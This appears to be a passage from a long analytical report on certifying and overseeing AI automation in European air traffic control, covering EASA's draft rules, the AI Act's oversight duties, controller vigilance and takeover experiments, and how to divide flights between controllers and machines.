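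EASA's proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper covers level 3 and also extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and reward, and may find solutions that no engineer specified. Symbolic AI uses explicit rules and logic. The consultation closed on 12 August 2026, and in early December EASA's consultation page still had only the proposed version.

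The wider scope could affect Maastricht's plan to certify ARGOS under the current process. Waller groups "search and optimisation methods" with expert systems. If the final guidance does the same, the centre may have to supply the evidence required for AI systems for ARGOS's rule-based search for clearances, even though that search looks like conventional software.

### How the AI Act reaches a control room

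Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires designers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply directly to air traffic control providers. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main law on aviation safety, so that the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts detailed rules under that law for AI systems that are safety components. This is a weaker duty than complying with those requirements, so the Commission can adapt the human oversight requirement to aviation.

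In July 2026 the EU changed parts of this chain with its "digital omnibus" on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The general high-risk rules for AI in regulated products will now apply only from August 2028, because standards and national authorities were not ready. The original proposal, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), would have linked the start date to the availability of standards and other support, but the final law sets a fixed date. The aviation amendments, however, have applied since 27 July 2026. The omnibus also adds the same duty to seven more articles of the Basic Regulation, including those on air traffic controllers. Future rules on controllers' licences and training will therefore have to take human oversight into account where they concern such AI.

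The omnibus also changes the definition of a safety component. A system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. According to the preamble, this excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as user assistance, service efficiency or automation. Manufacturers could describe many control room tools in those terms. But a component also qualifies if its failure would endanger people, whatever its purpose, so software that sends turn instructions to airliners would clearly be covered.

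A tool that only suggests shorter routes to save fuel is harder to classify. If controllers reliably reject unsafe suggestions, its failure may endanger nobody. Whether the tool counts as a safety component may therefore depend on how well people check it, and EASA warns authorities not to assume that this checking is reliable.

### The aviation rules so far

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first draft rules on AI as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that the rules prepare for "AI-based assistance and AI-human teaming", which are levels 1 and 2. According to its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA based the work on Issue 02.

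The draft also limits AI whatever its level. EASA told Halldale that it would initially cap the criticality of AI systems, meaning how serious the consequences of a failure could be. This cap could matter more to a control centre than the level. A wrong turn instruction can cause a collision at AI level 2B or 3A, so a low cap could exclude an automated controller even with a person watching.

EASA would also prohibit safety-related AI from learning in operation. Developers would train models offline and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented change. As the draft stands, Maastricht could not use the models on Hendrickx's list that train while the system is running. It could still retrain a climb forecaster on last month's flights, test the new version and then install it.

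NPA 2025-07 is a general framework. EASA plans to connect it to the existing rules for each part of aviation in a second proposal. The terms of reference list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that EASA intends to amend, including those for air traffic service providers, their ground equipment and controllers' licences. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that the second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* did not yet list it in late May, and in September EASA mentioned only the first proposal among its recent work.

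Applicants do not have to wait for all this. EASA wrote in its 2023 roadmap that it was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular project. Applicants who take this route have less certainty in advance about what the agency will demand.

### The gap between level 2 rules and SESAR level 4

SESAR's target for 2045 lies beyond the draft rules, as a comparison of the levels shows.

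| EASA AI level | Main new subject of the evidence | EASA's work by December 2026 | Matching SESAR level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A and 1B | Data, training and explanations | Draft rules | 0 and 1 |
| 2A and 2B | Sharing tasks and authority | Draft rules | 2 and 3 |
| 3A | Supervision, with intervention on an alert | Draft guidance | 4 |
| 3B | Safety without a person to step in | Draft guidance | None |
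| Beyond 3B | Not yet defined | Open question | None |

The last row comes from Soudain, who adds a box after level 3 for "autonomous AI", marked with a question mark. The note beside the box describes this as future work, if such AI is acceptable for high-risk uses in aviation under Article 14.

SESAR level 4 is less ambitious than that, because a person remains available, so the open question about autonomous AI does not by itself rule out the Master Plan's final phase. But Article 14 could still cause difficulty, because a safeguarder who sees nothing until the machine raises an alert may not be overseeing it effectively. The programme could argue that oversight should suit the context, and that a reliable alert with enough time to respond is sufficient. Whether that argument succeeds will depend more on evidence about takeovers than on the wording of the law.

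The timetable is also tight. At the pace of past SESAR solutions, a level 4 system would have to be ready for use between 2030 and 2035 to be in full service by 2045, and rules can take years to make. According to EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026), the agency began the work that admitted ACAS Xa, the newer cockpit collision avoidance system, in December 2019, and the regulation followed in March 2025. The process took more than five years, although ACAS Xa does much the same job as its predecessor.

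EASA's present phase of AI work runs until 2027. If it started on level 3 rules in 2028 and needed as long as it did for ACAS Xa, the rules would be ready in 2033. The 2045 date would still be possible, but Europe would have little time to learn from AI at level 2 before writing rules for level 3. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at level 2 or 3A before 2035. This is a trainer's summary, not an official schedule. If it is right, AI tools for SESAR level 2 would get their first approvals in 2035 at the earliest, which is the Master Plan's target year for Europe to reach that level.

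### Too slow, too general or too permissive?

EASA's planning lends some support to the objection that the rules are too slow. In April 2019, the agency proposed changes to the requirements for safety assessments in air traffic management. It now considers that proposal "no longer relevant" and plans another for 2027, with a decision in 2028. For dynamic airspace configuration, one of the Master Plan's objectives for 2035, EASA expects to start work on the rules in 2028 and finish in 2030. Providers would then have five years to put dynamic airspace configuration into service.

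Some of this delay is hard to avoid, because EASA has to consult the public and the Commission has to adopt any binding regulation. Special conditions allow individual projects to move faster than the general rules. Writing the rules faster would not shorten the most difficult part of the work for level 4, which is collecting evidence that the machine is safe and that people can take over from it. The objection is stronger for simple tools at level 1, where the evidence may be ready long before the rules.

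NPA 2025-07 is also very general, because it has to cover both software that finds damage in photographs of an aircraft and software that sends turn instructions to pilots. A requirement for representative data makes sense for both, but it does not specify how many storms, radio failures or unusual climbs a control centre's data should include. The second proposal may settle some of these details. Until it appears, an applicant in air traffic management has to work them out with the authority.

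Pilots' organisations have the opposite worry, that AI could be given too much authority. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) told Halldale that it would caution against any framework that could be read as giving AI operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical work. *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), a joint paper with the international pilots' federation, argues that AI must support pilots, not replace them, and that people must keep full control. EASA cannot accept this position without giving up level 2B, at which the AI has partial authority.

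The pilots' position has the advantage of a clear boundary, which EASA's approach lacks. But it would rule out giving a machine authority even if the evidence showed that the machine was safer. EASA's approach leaves that possibility open, but it requires a judgement about how much evidence is enough. Staff may also doubt how much influence they have on that judgement. EASA received 900 comments from 34 organisations when it consulted on Issue 02 in 2023. In Soudain's breakdown, about half came from industry and 10% from air navigation service providers, with no separate category for staff organisations.

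### HUCAN's proposal to certify by level of automation

HUCAN, a research project of the SESAR Joint Undertaking, looked for a better way to certify advanced automation. *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation*, by Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, compares existing and emerging approaches, including EASA's guidance, against nine criteria such as safety, accountability and human factors. The paper predates NPA 2025-07. Its main finding is a "human gap", meaning that the approaches treat trust, accountability and human-machine interaction as principles but seldom require applicants to prove they have met them.

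Lanzi and colleagues trace part of the problem to the methods engineers use for aircraft systems, which examine what would follow if a component failed. These methods are less suited to accidents in which every component works as intended. For example, a machine and a controller might both detect the same conflict and each turn a different aircraft, so that the two turns cancel each other out and the aircraft are still on course to lose separation.

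The project proposes that the level of automation determine much of what an applicant has to show. It also calls for enforceable human factors standards instead of guidelines, and for assessments early enough for designers to change the controller's role or choose a lower level of automation. Certification would apply to a particular use, which may vary from one location to another.

Tying certification to levels makes sense for questions about people, because the level largely determines what the controller has to do. EASA already adjusts its objectives by level. But levels alone are a weak basis for certification. The researchers applied the SESAR and EASA scales to four concepts for flexible airspace and capacity and found it unclear how to classify some functions, especially decision support and prediction. If a higher level brings stricter duties, applicants will have a reason to argue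 for the lower one. EASA's rule that doubtful cases take the higher level limits this incentive.

Local certification is also a good idea up to a point. A program that works well over the North Sea may do badly among summer storms over the Alps, and the controllers who take over from it will have different traffic and training in each centre. But if every centre had to repeat the whole process, Europe would lose much of the benefit of common software. A manufacturer could provide the evidence about the program once, and each centre could then show that the program suits its airspace and staff.

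Lanzi and colleagues add that developers usually know more than regulators about what a system can do and how it might fail. This makes enforceable standards more useful, because an authority can check a result against a limit without understanding every detail of the model. For human factors, the limit might be the minimum share of wrong solutions that a supervising controller must catch, or the maximum time for a takeover. To set either limit, regulators would first need to know how well controllers perform these tasks.

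## Can controllers supervise automation and take over?

SESAR levels 3 and 4 require different abilities from a controller. At level 3, the controller has to notice an error while the machine otherwise seems to work normally. At level 4, the controller is allowed to ignore the traffic until an alert comes, and must then understand it quickly enough to control it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call these tasks error detection and handover, and consider error detection more demanding. That ranking is doubtful in air traffic control, because two airliners keep getting closer while the controller works out what is going on, whereas a radiologist who takes over from a failed program can usually study the scan a little longer.

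Bainbridge, the psychologist whose work IFATCA cites, called difficulties like these the "ironies of automation". In a 2019 master's thesis from Delft, *Enhancement of Air Traffic Controller's Task Engagement for Smooth Transition*, Kim applies one of these ironies to controllers. Designers introduce a machine because it should do the work better than a person, then ask a person to check its work. The machine may weigh more factors, and more precisely, than the person can follow.

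### Attention fades when little happens

Even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Bainbridge took this finding from early research on vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare events. MINIMA, a SESAR research project, tested how this limit affects professional controllers.

Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, had 14 Italian controllers supervise simulated traffic around Munich airport in two 45-minute sessions. In one session, the automation stayed at its highest setting, and the controllers were to step in only if aircraft were in danger of losing separation. In the other, software estimated each controller's vigilance from brain waves and gave some of the work back when vigilance was low. Between the first and last five minutes,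 the vigilance score fell by 49.9% with constant high automation and by 21.4% with adaptive automation. The software classed the controllers as having low vigilance for about 60% of the high-automation session and 39% of the adaptive one. They also took slightly longer to look at newly arrived aircraft in the high-automation session.

These figures may misstate the size of the fall. The researchers calibrated the score on a quiet 15-minute session, assuming that vigilance was high in the first five minutes and low in the last five. The score might therefore respond to anything that changes with time, such as growing familiarity with the task. The researchers also had no measure of how well the controllers did their job, because the automation left the controllers almost nothing to do. The experiment is good evidence that attention fades within 45 minutes, but it does not show how many conflicts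 a controller in that state would miss.

*Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring the effect, although its 12 volunteers were not controllers. For about 90 minutes, they watched a simplified autopilot display and judged whether each significant change followed a rule. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart, and the volunteers reacted more slowly after longer waits. Their eye movements during this disengagement differed from those during the gradual loss of vigilance over the session. A device that detects only drowsiness could therefore miss a controller who is awake but thinking about something else. A level 4 controller might wait for hours, but would at least have an alert to regain their attention.

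### Relying on a machine that is usually right

An attentive controller may still check too little. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced controllers a tool that detected conflicts in simulated "free flight", a concept in which pilots share responsibility for decisions with controllers. When the tool was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. In a second experiment, the tool was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

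One simulated conflict is not enough to estimate how often controllers would miss conflicts in daily work. But the tool only helped controllers detect conflicts, which would put it at SESAR level 0. Controllers can therefore rely too much on a tool that makes no decisions, and IFATCA's rule that AI may only support decisions does not prevent this.

Controllers who rely too heavily on a tool can still miss fewer conflicts with it than without it. Suppose controllers working alone miss 2 conflicts in 1,000. They then get a tool that finds 995 of the 1,000, and they rely on it so heavily that they catch only four of the five it misses. Together they miss one conflict, half as many as before. If the tool finds only 980 and the controllers again catch four-fifths of the rest, they miss four conflicts, twice as many as without it. Both tools find at least 98% of conflicts, so a controller could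 hardly tell from experience which one is safe to rely on that heavily.

The most dangerous automation errors also remove the controller's reason to check. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (Borghini, Latrach and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in Toulouse that included such an error. Of the 20 controllers who took part, 17 provided usable data. They handled dense traffic, with more than 15 aircraft at a time, for three eight-minute periods. They first had advanced tools, including a program that resolved conflicts through small speed changes, then only basic tools, and finally the advanced tools with faults. In the last period, the program marked aircraft as dealt with without resolving their conflict.

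This is close to what a supervisor at level 3 would have to detect, but the researchers mainly wanted to measure mental states. They found that controllers performed best when brain-wave measures of workload, attention, stress, vigilance and effort were closely connected. But their performance score is a poor guide to safety. It divides an expert's rating by the controller's own rating and by the time the controller took to answer a pop-up question. If the expert rates two controllers at 4 and both answer equally fast, one who rates their own work at 2 scores twice as high as one who rates it at 4. The three periods also came in the same order for everyone, so practice or tiredness may explain some of the differences between periods.

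### Rebuilding the picture of the traffic

Controllers use "the picture" to mean their running knowledge of where the aircraft are, what they are about to do and which of them may become a problem. Kim cites an experiment on navigating a car in which full automation left people's perception of basic facts intact but reduced their understanding of what those facts meant. A controller who takes over might likewise read every label on the screen correctly and still not see which two aircraft may become a problem.

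Kim tested whether questions about the traffic could help maintain that understanding. Eight students and doctoral candidates, none of them professional controllers, supervised a fully automated sector with about 12 aircraft, all at the same flight level. A yes-or-no question appeared roughly every 100 seconds. Easy questions covered details such as whether a certain aircraft was of the heavy type, and harder ones covered how soon a conflict would become critical. The automation stopped after 7 minutes of supervision, or up to 29 minutes with short breaks, and the participants then had to resolve conflicts by hand for 4 minutes.

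When the questions had been harder, participants reported a smaller jump in workload a minute after the failure. But they did not significantly increase the distance between aircraft, reduce conflict alerts or shorten detours. With only eight people, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. It also had no runs without questions, so it cannot show whether asking questions is better than letting people monitor without them. Participants also came to expect failures, which controllers would have little reason to do if their system failed once every few years.

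Skill decay is slower, and experiments that last a few hours cannot detect it. Kim, following Bainbridge, writes that an expert who has only monitored for a long time may start to work like a beginner. The controller gives an instruction, waits to see its effect and then corrects it, instead of giving one well-judged instruction at the start. Each conflict therefore takes longer to resolve, at a time when several may need attention.

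AUTOPACE, another SESAR project, studied how to prepare controllers for the automation of 2050. According to CORDIS's *AUTOMATION PACE*, the EU's summary of the project, AUTOPACE used theories of attention to predict that controllers would lose track of the traffic and might also develop a "fear of automation", meaning stress about a possible failure. It proposed training in attention and in coping with stress, and criteria for selecting future controllers. But the project was at the earliest stage of research and ended with hypotheses about workload and a preliminary plan for testing them, so it provides no evidence that the training would work.

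### When a sector holds more aircraft than a person can handle

In principle, a person could have controlled the traffic in these experiments. But SESAR also aims to increase capacity through automation, and the extra traffic can make a takeover impossible even for a perfectly attentive controller.

If a controller can safely handle 15 aircraft at once and each spends 12 minutes in the sector, the sector can accept 75 flights an hour. Suppose automation raises the limit to 25 aircraft, or 125 flights an hour, and then fails while the sector is full.

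The controller now has 25 aircraft, ten more than the normal limit. The work grows faster than the number of aircraft, because any two may come into conflict. Fifteen aircraft form 105 pairs and 25 form 300, so if the same share of pairs come into conflict, the controller has almost three times as many conflicts to resolve as at the normal limit.

If the aircraft are spread evenly along their routes, about two leave each minute, so with no new arrivals the number would fall to 15 in just under five minutes. But airliners cannot stop at the sector boundary, and neighbouring sectors need time to turn them away or put them in holding patterns. If it takes ten minutes to stop the flow, the sector returns to 15 aircraft after about 15 minutes. If the neighbours only reduce the flow to the manual rate of 75 an hour, the return to 15 takes 22 minutes.

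For those 15 to 22 minutes, something other than the controller has to keep the aircraft apart. Better engineering makes such failures rarer, but a US report from the National Academies Press concludes that some failures are inevitable however well engineers design and test the system.

The machine could issue only clearances that would stay safe without further instructions until the extra aircraft have gone. NATS teaches controllers to arrange traffic this way where possible, but here the arrangement would have to last up to 22 minutes. Vertical separation is well suited to this, because two aircraft cruising at different levels stay apart until one changes level. Sideways separation is less durable, because an aircraft that flies 22 knots faster than forecast will be 8 miles ahead of its predicted position after 22 minutes, and the minimum separation is only 5 miles. Climbing aircraft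 would need free levels ahead of them. All of this takes up airspace, so the sector might no longer have room for 25 aircraft.

The provider could also shorten the dangerous period by agreeing beforehand with neighbouring centres how they will cut traffic, and by keeping extra controllers ready to split the sector. Two controllers would then have 12 or 13 aircraft each, which is within the manual limit. But they would still need time to learn the traffic, and a provider that has used automation to save staff may not have a second controller available.

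A redundant system could take over in seconds if it did not fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose each system fails once in 10,000 hours and takes an hour to repair. If the failures are independent, both systems will be down in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. If 5% of failures affect both systems, perhaps because they share a software error, both will fail together about once in 200,000 hours, or 23 years of continuous operation. If a hundred sectors each used such a pair, one sector would lose both systems roughly every three months.

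The remaining option is to keep the limit at 15 aircraft and use automation only to make the work easier. The controller can then still take over if the automation fails, but the sector gains no capacity.

### Two failures

The Überlingen collision of 2002 and the British flight-plan failure of 2023 are both relevant to parts of this problem, although neither involved an automated controller.

Late on 1 July 2002, a controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone connection. The controller was busy with a late arrival at another airport and did not notice in time that a Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen. About 43 seconds before the collision, the controller instructed the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS advised the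 Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

Controllers in Karlsruhe received a conflict alert about two minutes before the collision and tried to warn Zurich by phone, but could not get through.

The Überlingen accident shows that a late instruction from a person can defeat a machine that is working correctly. Something similar could happen during a takeover at SESAR level 4 if a controller turns one aircraft while another is still carrying out the machine's last instruction. Designers therefore have to settle which instructions remain valid at each moment of the takeover and show them to the controller. But the accident is weak evidence about monitoring, because the controller's problems were too much work, too little help and equipment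 that was only partly working, rather than boredom or complacency caused by automation.

On 28 August 2023, software at NATS received a flight plan that it could not process because two points on the route, thousands of miles apart, had the same name. The software shut down to avoid passing on wrong data. The backup ran the same software and shut down for the same reason within seconds. Controllers still had radar, radio and about four hours of stored flight data. Before the stored data ran out, NATS cut traffic to what its staff could process by hand, about 60 flight plans an hour instead of several hundred. The failure disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 passengers, but controllers kept the aircraft safely apart.

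This incident is a good example of a safe fallback, because NATS had time to reduce traffic and most of the flights it held back were still on the ground. It also shows that an identical backup gives little protection against a software error. Staff took over the processing of flight plans, with hours to prepare. Controllers had never given up the task of separating aircraft, so the incident does not show that they can take it over from a machine. If an automated controller failed in a full sector, people would have minutes to take over, and the aircraft would already be in the air.

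### Ways to keep controllers ready

Adaptive automation, as tested in MINIMA, gives work back to controllers before they lose track of the traffic. Vigilance fell less with this system, which is encouraging, but Di Flumeri and colleagues did not compare it with one that returned work at random times, which they expect to be less effective. If random timing worked nearly as well, providers could alternate automated and manual periods without requiring controllers to wear electrodes.

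Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa (2026), in *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, reviewed 34 studies and found no model for predicting controllers' vigilance that had been validated in live operations. They suggest that a usable system must work for people it was not trained on, pass tests on real shifts, report its missed lapses and false alarms, and specify what happens after it detects a lapse. MINIMA's system meets only the last condition.

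False alarms could be a serious problem if lapses are rare. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of a controller's lapses and raises a false alarm in 10% of the other checks. If the controller has a lapse in 2% of checks, 1,000 checks will produce 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones. Aich and colleagues add that existing systems do not reliably distinguish a controller who has too little to do from one who has too much. An adaptive system that confused the two would give more work to an overloaded controller. In the sector with 25 aircraft, the system could in any case return only some of the flights to the controller.

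Attention guidance is easier to install, because it needs only an eye tracker and the screen. In MINIMA's low-automation mode, the screen highlighted any aircraft that had flown 1.5 nautical miles since the controller last looked at it. An aircraft approaching an airport at 240 knots covers that distance in about 22 seconds. At a cruising speed of 480 knots, it takes only 11 seconds, so a controller with 25 aircraft would have to look at a different one about every half second to avoid highlights. A centre such as Maastricht would need a more relaxed rule.

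Controllers can also look at an aircraft without thinking about it. The controllers in MINIMA moved their eyes to new points slightly more often in the fully automated session, although their vigilance scores were lower. The adaptive session combined attention guidance with manual work, questions about the traffic and a larger sector, so the experiment cannot show how much the guidance contributed.

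Simulator practice is a more direct answer to skill decay. Instructors can stage failures that a controller may never meet at work, such as the system marking an unresolved conflict as resolved. But practice has to be frequent. A controller who now resolves three conflicts an hour for 1,000 hours a year gets 3,000 chances to practise, while six hours in a simulator with ten conflicts an hour provide 60. Simulator practice need not match the 3,000, but IFATCA's minimum of one refresher a year looks low for somebody who otherwise only supervises.

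Simulators are also poor at reproducing surprise, because people expect something to go wrong. A provider could make the test more realistic by running long sessions in which nothing fails on most days. That would be expensive, but it would measure the ability that level 4 requires.

Gaube and colleagues offer a framework for organising these measures. Developed from a 2025 seminar, it covers many fields, including air traffic control, and provides a template for documenting who oversees what. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a person's presence alone is not enough. The person must understand enough to recognise when to act and have enough control to change the outcome. Otherwise, the organisation has given someone responsibility without the power to prevent harm, which is IFATCA's complaint about liability.

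The framework also distinguishes real-time oversight from slower kinds. In a control centre, a controller might stop a single turn, engineers might notice over several weeks that climb forecasts are getting worse, and a compliance officer might require changes to the software. The slower kinds are valuable at SESAR level 4, where the controller sees little of what the machine does, but they cannot resolve an immediate conflict between two aircraft.

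The framework sets no minimum performance for controllers, and the experiments do not provide the figures that regulators would need to set one. A realistic test for level 3 would have to introduce wrong instructions after a long period without any. At level 4, the provider would have to arrange the traffic so that it stays safe for longer than the slowest controllers need to rebuild their mental picture of it. This is easier when flights are more predictable.

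## Which flights and decisions can be left to the machine?

Predictable flights are the natural candidates for automation, but a provider has to decide what to hand over. It can limit the machine to certain functions (such as proposing turns), flights, parts of the airspace or phases of flight. Each limit creates a boundary where a person and a machine have to coordinate.

### Where to draw the line

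Under a limit by function, the machine advises and the controller decides, for every flight. This is IFATCA's rule for AI, and SESAR levels 1 and 2 work in a similar way. The machine saves work only if the controller can judge a proposal faster than they could find a solution themselves. De Rooij and colleagues doubt that this is realistic for complex tasks, because checking a solution may mean analysing the traffic again. They compare the controller to an instructor who sits beside a trainee and watches every move.

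Limiting the machine to certain flights, as in ARGOS's second mode, avoids this double checking but allows mixed conflicts between the machine's flights and the controller's. If both react, they may keep responding to each other's corrections. De Rooij and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from flight-centric control, in which each controller follows particular flights instead of looking after a sector. An algorithm works out which of the two aircraft would have to deviate less from its planned path, and whoever controls that aircraft acts. This rule is harder to apply when a machine controls one of the aircraft. The machine probably has no information about the controller's plan to climb the other aircraft in two minutes, so the algorithm may choose a move that disrupts that plan.

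Dividing the work by airspace gives the machine one sector and a human controller the next. The two mainly have to coordinate flights that cross the border or pass close to it. Neighbouring centres already manage such borders with letters of agreement, which fix transfer points, height ranges and extra separation. These agreements leave fewer places where conflicts can occur, but they also restrict direct routes. The machine would have to handle everything in its sector, including storms and emergencies, and if it failed, somebody would have to take over the whole sector at once.

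Aircraft in different phases of flight share the same airspace, so the Master Plan's limit to "certain phases of flight" is not a limit by airspace. An airliner climbing under a controller's direction passes through levels where the machine may be controlling cruising traffic. A limit by phase can therefore produce mixed conflicts, between an aircraft under the controller and one under the machine, and it adds a handover whenever an aircraft levels off or begins its descent. It would work best where nearly all the traffic is in the same phase, for example above the level at which most climbs end.

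### Six controllers share a sector with a machine

De Rooij and colleagues tested a flight-by-flight limit on automation with six Maastricht controllers, who had almost 15 years of experience on average. After ten minutes of training and a scripted five-minute shift change, each controller worked through the same 90 minutes of simulated traffic. The airspace combined two sectors over the Netherlands and part of Germany. It held 15 to 30 aircraft at any time, and 104 flights passed through. As each flight approached, the controller either took it or delegated it to the machine, and could change this decision later.

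The researchers kept the machine simple so that controllers could predict what it would do. It brought its flights to the levels they needed and resolved conflicts between them by moving one aircraft up or down. It could not turn an aircraft or give it a shortcut, and it left all mixed conflicts to the controller.

The colour of each flight's label suggested whether the controller or the machine should take it. Each controller had a different colour scheme, which the researchers did not explain. Two schemes divided the traffic by whether a flight had to change level by more than 2,000 feet, and two divided it by sector. The fifth suggested manual control for every flight, and the sixth suggested automatic control for every flight. The researchers recorded who controlled each flight and who gave each instruction. They also asked controllers to rate their workload from 0 to 100 every three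 minutes and to fill in questionnaires.

Almost all the controllers departed from the suggested allocation. The one who followed it most closely did so after noticing that the machine had all of one sector. Even this controller delegated 46% of the flight time in the other sector, where the scheme suggested delegating none. Across all six sessions, the machine was in control for 77% of the flight time.

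But the controllers still gave 51% of the instructions. They often took a flight from the machine, gave it a shortcut and handed it back. Of the flights transferred between machine and controller, 43% spent less than a minute with the controller. Because only the controllers could turn aircraft, the limit by flight had partly turned back into a limit by function. This may explain why workload ratings showed no significant link with the share of flights the machine controlled. That share is therefore a poor measure of how much work a machine takes over.

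All six controllers paid less attention to the machine's flights, although they knew they were still responsible for them. In the only mixed conflict that became urgent, the short-term conflict alert surprised the controller, who had not noticed the machine's aircraft among "a sea of blue aircraft". The controllers avoided the other potential mixed conflicts in good time.

The controllers had very little trust in the machine after the training, but their trust largely recovered as they watched it perform well. This is a modest result, because the researchers had programmed the machine to be perfect and left out wind, radio calls and slow pilots. The experiment also could not show which scheme was best, because it had only six people and each used a different scheme. It does suggest that controllers are willing to share a sector with a machine in easy conditions, and that they have to keep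 stepping in if it can do only part of the job.

### One flight's simplicity depends on the others

One of the six controllers kept a slow, low-flying Beluga cargo aircraft under manual control, although it never changed level and counted as a simple overflight under the 2,000-foot rule. Maastricht does not control the airspace just below, and traffic there might have affected the flight in real operations.

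A flight's own route and level are not enough to classify it. For example, flight A, cruising at 35,000 feet, needs no instructions until flight B is due to pass 3 miles from it at the same level. One of them then has to move, but this is still easy because the machine can raise A to 36,000 feet until B has passed.

If flight C will also be near the same point at 36,000 feet, and the controller is climbing flight D to 34,000 feet just below, neither A nor B can move 1,000 feet up or down. Their own routes, levels and speeds have not changed. The Delft machine, which resolved such conflicts with 1,000-foot changes, would have no safe move left. The simplest solution may be to stop D at 33,000 feet and lower A to 34,000, but the controller is handling D. If one party has to control all the flights that affect each other, D's climb means that the controller must also take the three level flights,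 A, B and C, from the machine.

This happens more often as traffic grows. If any two flights in a sector have a 5% chance of affecting each other, independently of the rest, a flight with ten others around it has a 60% chance of affecting none of them (0.95 to the tenth power). The chance falls to 36% with 20 others and 21% with 30. A rule that gave the machine only isolated flights would give it the smallest share of the traffic when controllers most need help. The machine could take more if it were also allowed groups of interacting flights, but it would then need to be good at resolving conflicts as well as recognising isolated flights.

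In a later experiment, de Rooij added single flights to snapshots of real traffic and asked controllers how complex each added flight was. The answers seemed to depend mostly on possible interactions with other aircraft. Controllers differed in their judgements but reliably identified the simplest and most complex flights, so a provider could start with the clearest cases without adapting the sorting to each controller. In a final simulation with a more capable machine, controllers preferred allocating flights by interactions rather than by traffic flows, and allocating by interactions was slightly more efficient. Neither result shows how often the sorting would give the machine a flight it could not handle.

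### Do controllers accept a machine's solutions?

A limit by function avoids the sorting problem, but its benefits depend on what controllers do with the machine's advice. MUFASA, a SESAR project, tested whether controllers reject advice because machines solve conflicts differently from them. The researchers recorded 16 experienced controllers as they resolved simulated conflicts (Westin, 2017, *Strategic Conformance*). They later showed the same controllers these conflicts again, with advice that appeared to come from software but was either the controller's own earlier solution or a colleague's different but safe one.

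Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues' and responded to them faster. But they still rejected 61 of 256 replays of their own solutions (24%), according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*.

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn studied why controllers accept or reject automation, with 14 Swedish participants. Nine trainees accepted 14 of 18 solutions that matched their own style and 12 of 18 that did not, a difference that could easily be chance. Five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 solutions, whether or not they matched the controllers' style. They rated solutions slightly safer when the researchers attributed them to a human, although the solutions were the same.

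This may be partly because controllers do not solve a conflict the same way each time. Westin found that they were consistent about broad choices, such as whether to send an aircraft in front of another or behind it, but less consistent about which way to turn it and by how much. A controller who rejects an old solution may simply prefer another good one that day.

MUFASA's successor, MAHALO, used machine learning to produce some of its advice. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report results from 32 of the 34 participating controllers, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Each controller completed 18 short runs. The advice imitated that controller, imitated the whole group, or came from a program that ignored human preferences and searched for an optimal solution. The screen showed the proposed heading alone, with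 a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or with both the diagram and a written explanation.

Imitating controllers' own solutions did not reliably help. In one Italian scenario, controllers agreed most with the optimised advice, which aimed to keep the aircraft 6.6 miles apart. In one Swedish scenario, where it aimed for 10.5 miles, they agreed with it least. Controllers generally responded better when the proposed distance was close to the one they usually chose. Letting them adjust this distance could therefore be useful, as long as they could not reduce it below a safe margin. The personal models were also weak imitations, because the researchers had to build them from patterns in only six earlier solutions per conflict from each controller.

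More explanation had no significant overall effect, and in some cases acceptance and agreement were highest when the screen showed the least explanation. Lower acceptance does not necessarily mean the explanation failed, because a controller who can see that the machine's target is 10 miles when 7 would do has a good reason to change the advice. MAHALO recorded responses on a scale from accepting the advice as given to altering or rejecting it, so its results cannot be reduced to a single acceptance rate comparable with MUFASA's. CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* reports that controllers were open to the system but less keen to accept every solution without inspecting it first.

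Vaiopoulos (2023), in *Interface design for human-automation collaboration in highly automated ATC environments*, tested visual explanations with 15 active Maastricht controllers. The explanations helped them understand the automation's plans and the reasons for them. The controllers' opinions of the interface correlated with their attitudes to new technology, so a group of enthusiasts might give a misleadingly good result. The test used static traffic, so it is unclear whether controllers could use the explanations while conflicts were developing. The findings cover understanding and opinions but include no acceptance rate.

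### Showing all the safe options

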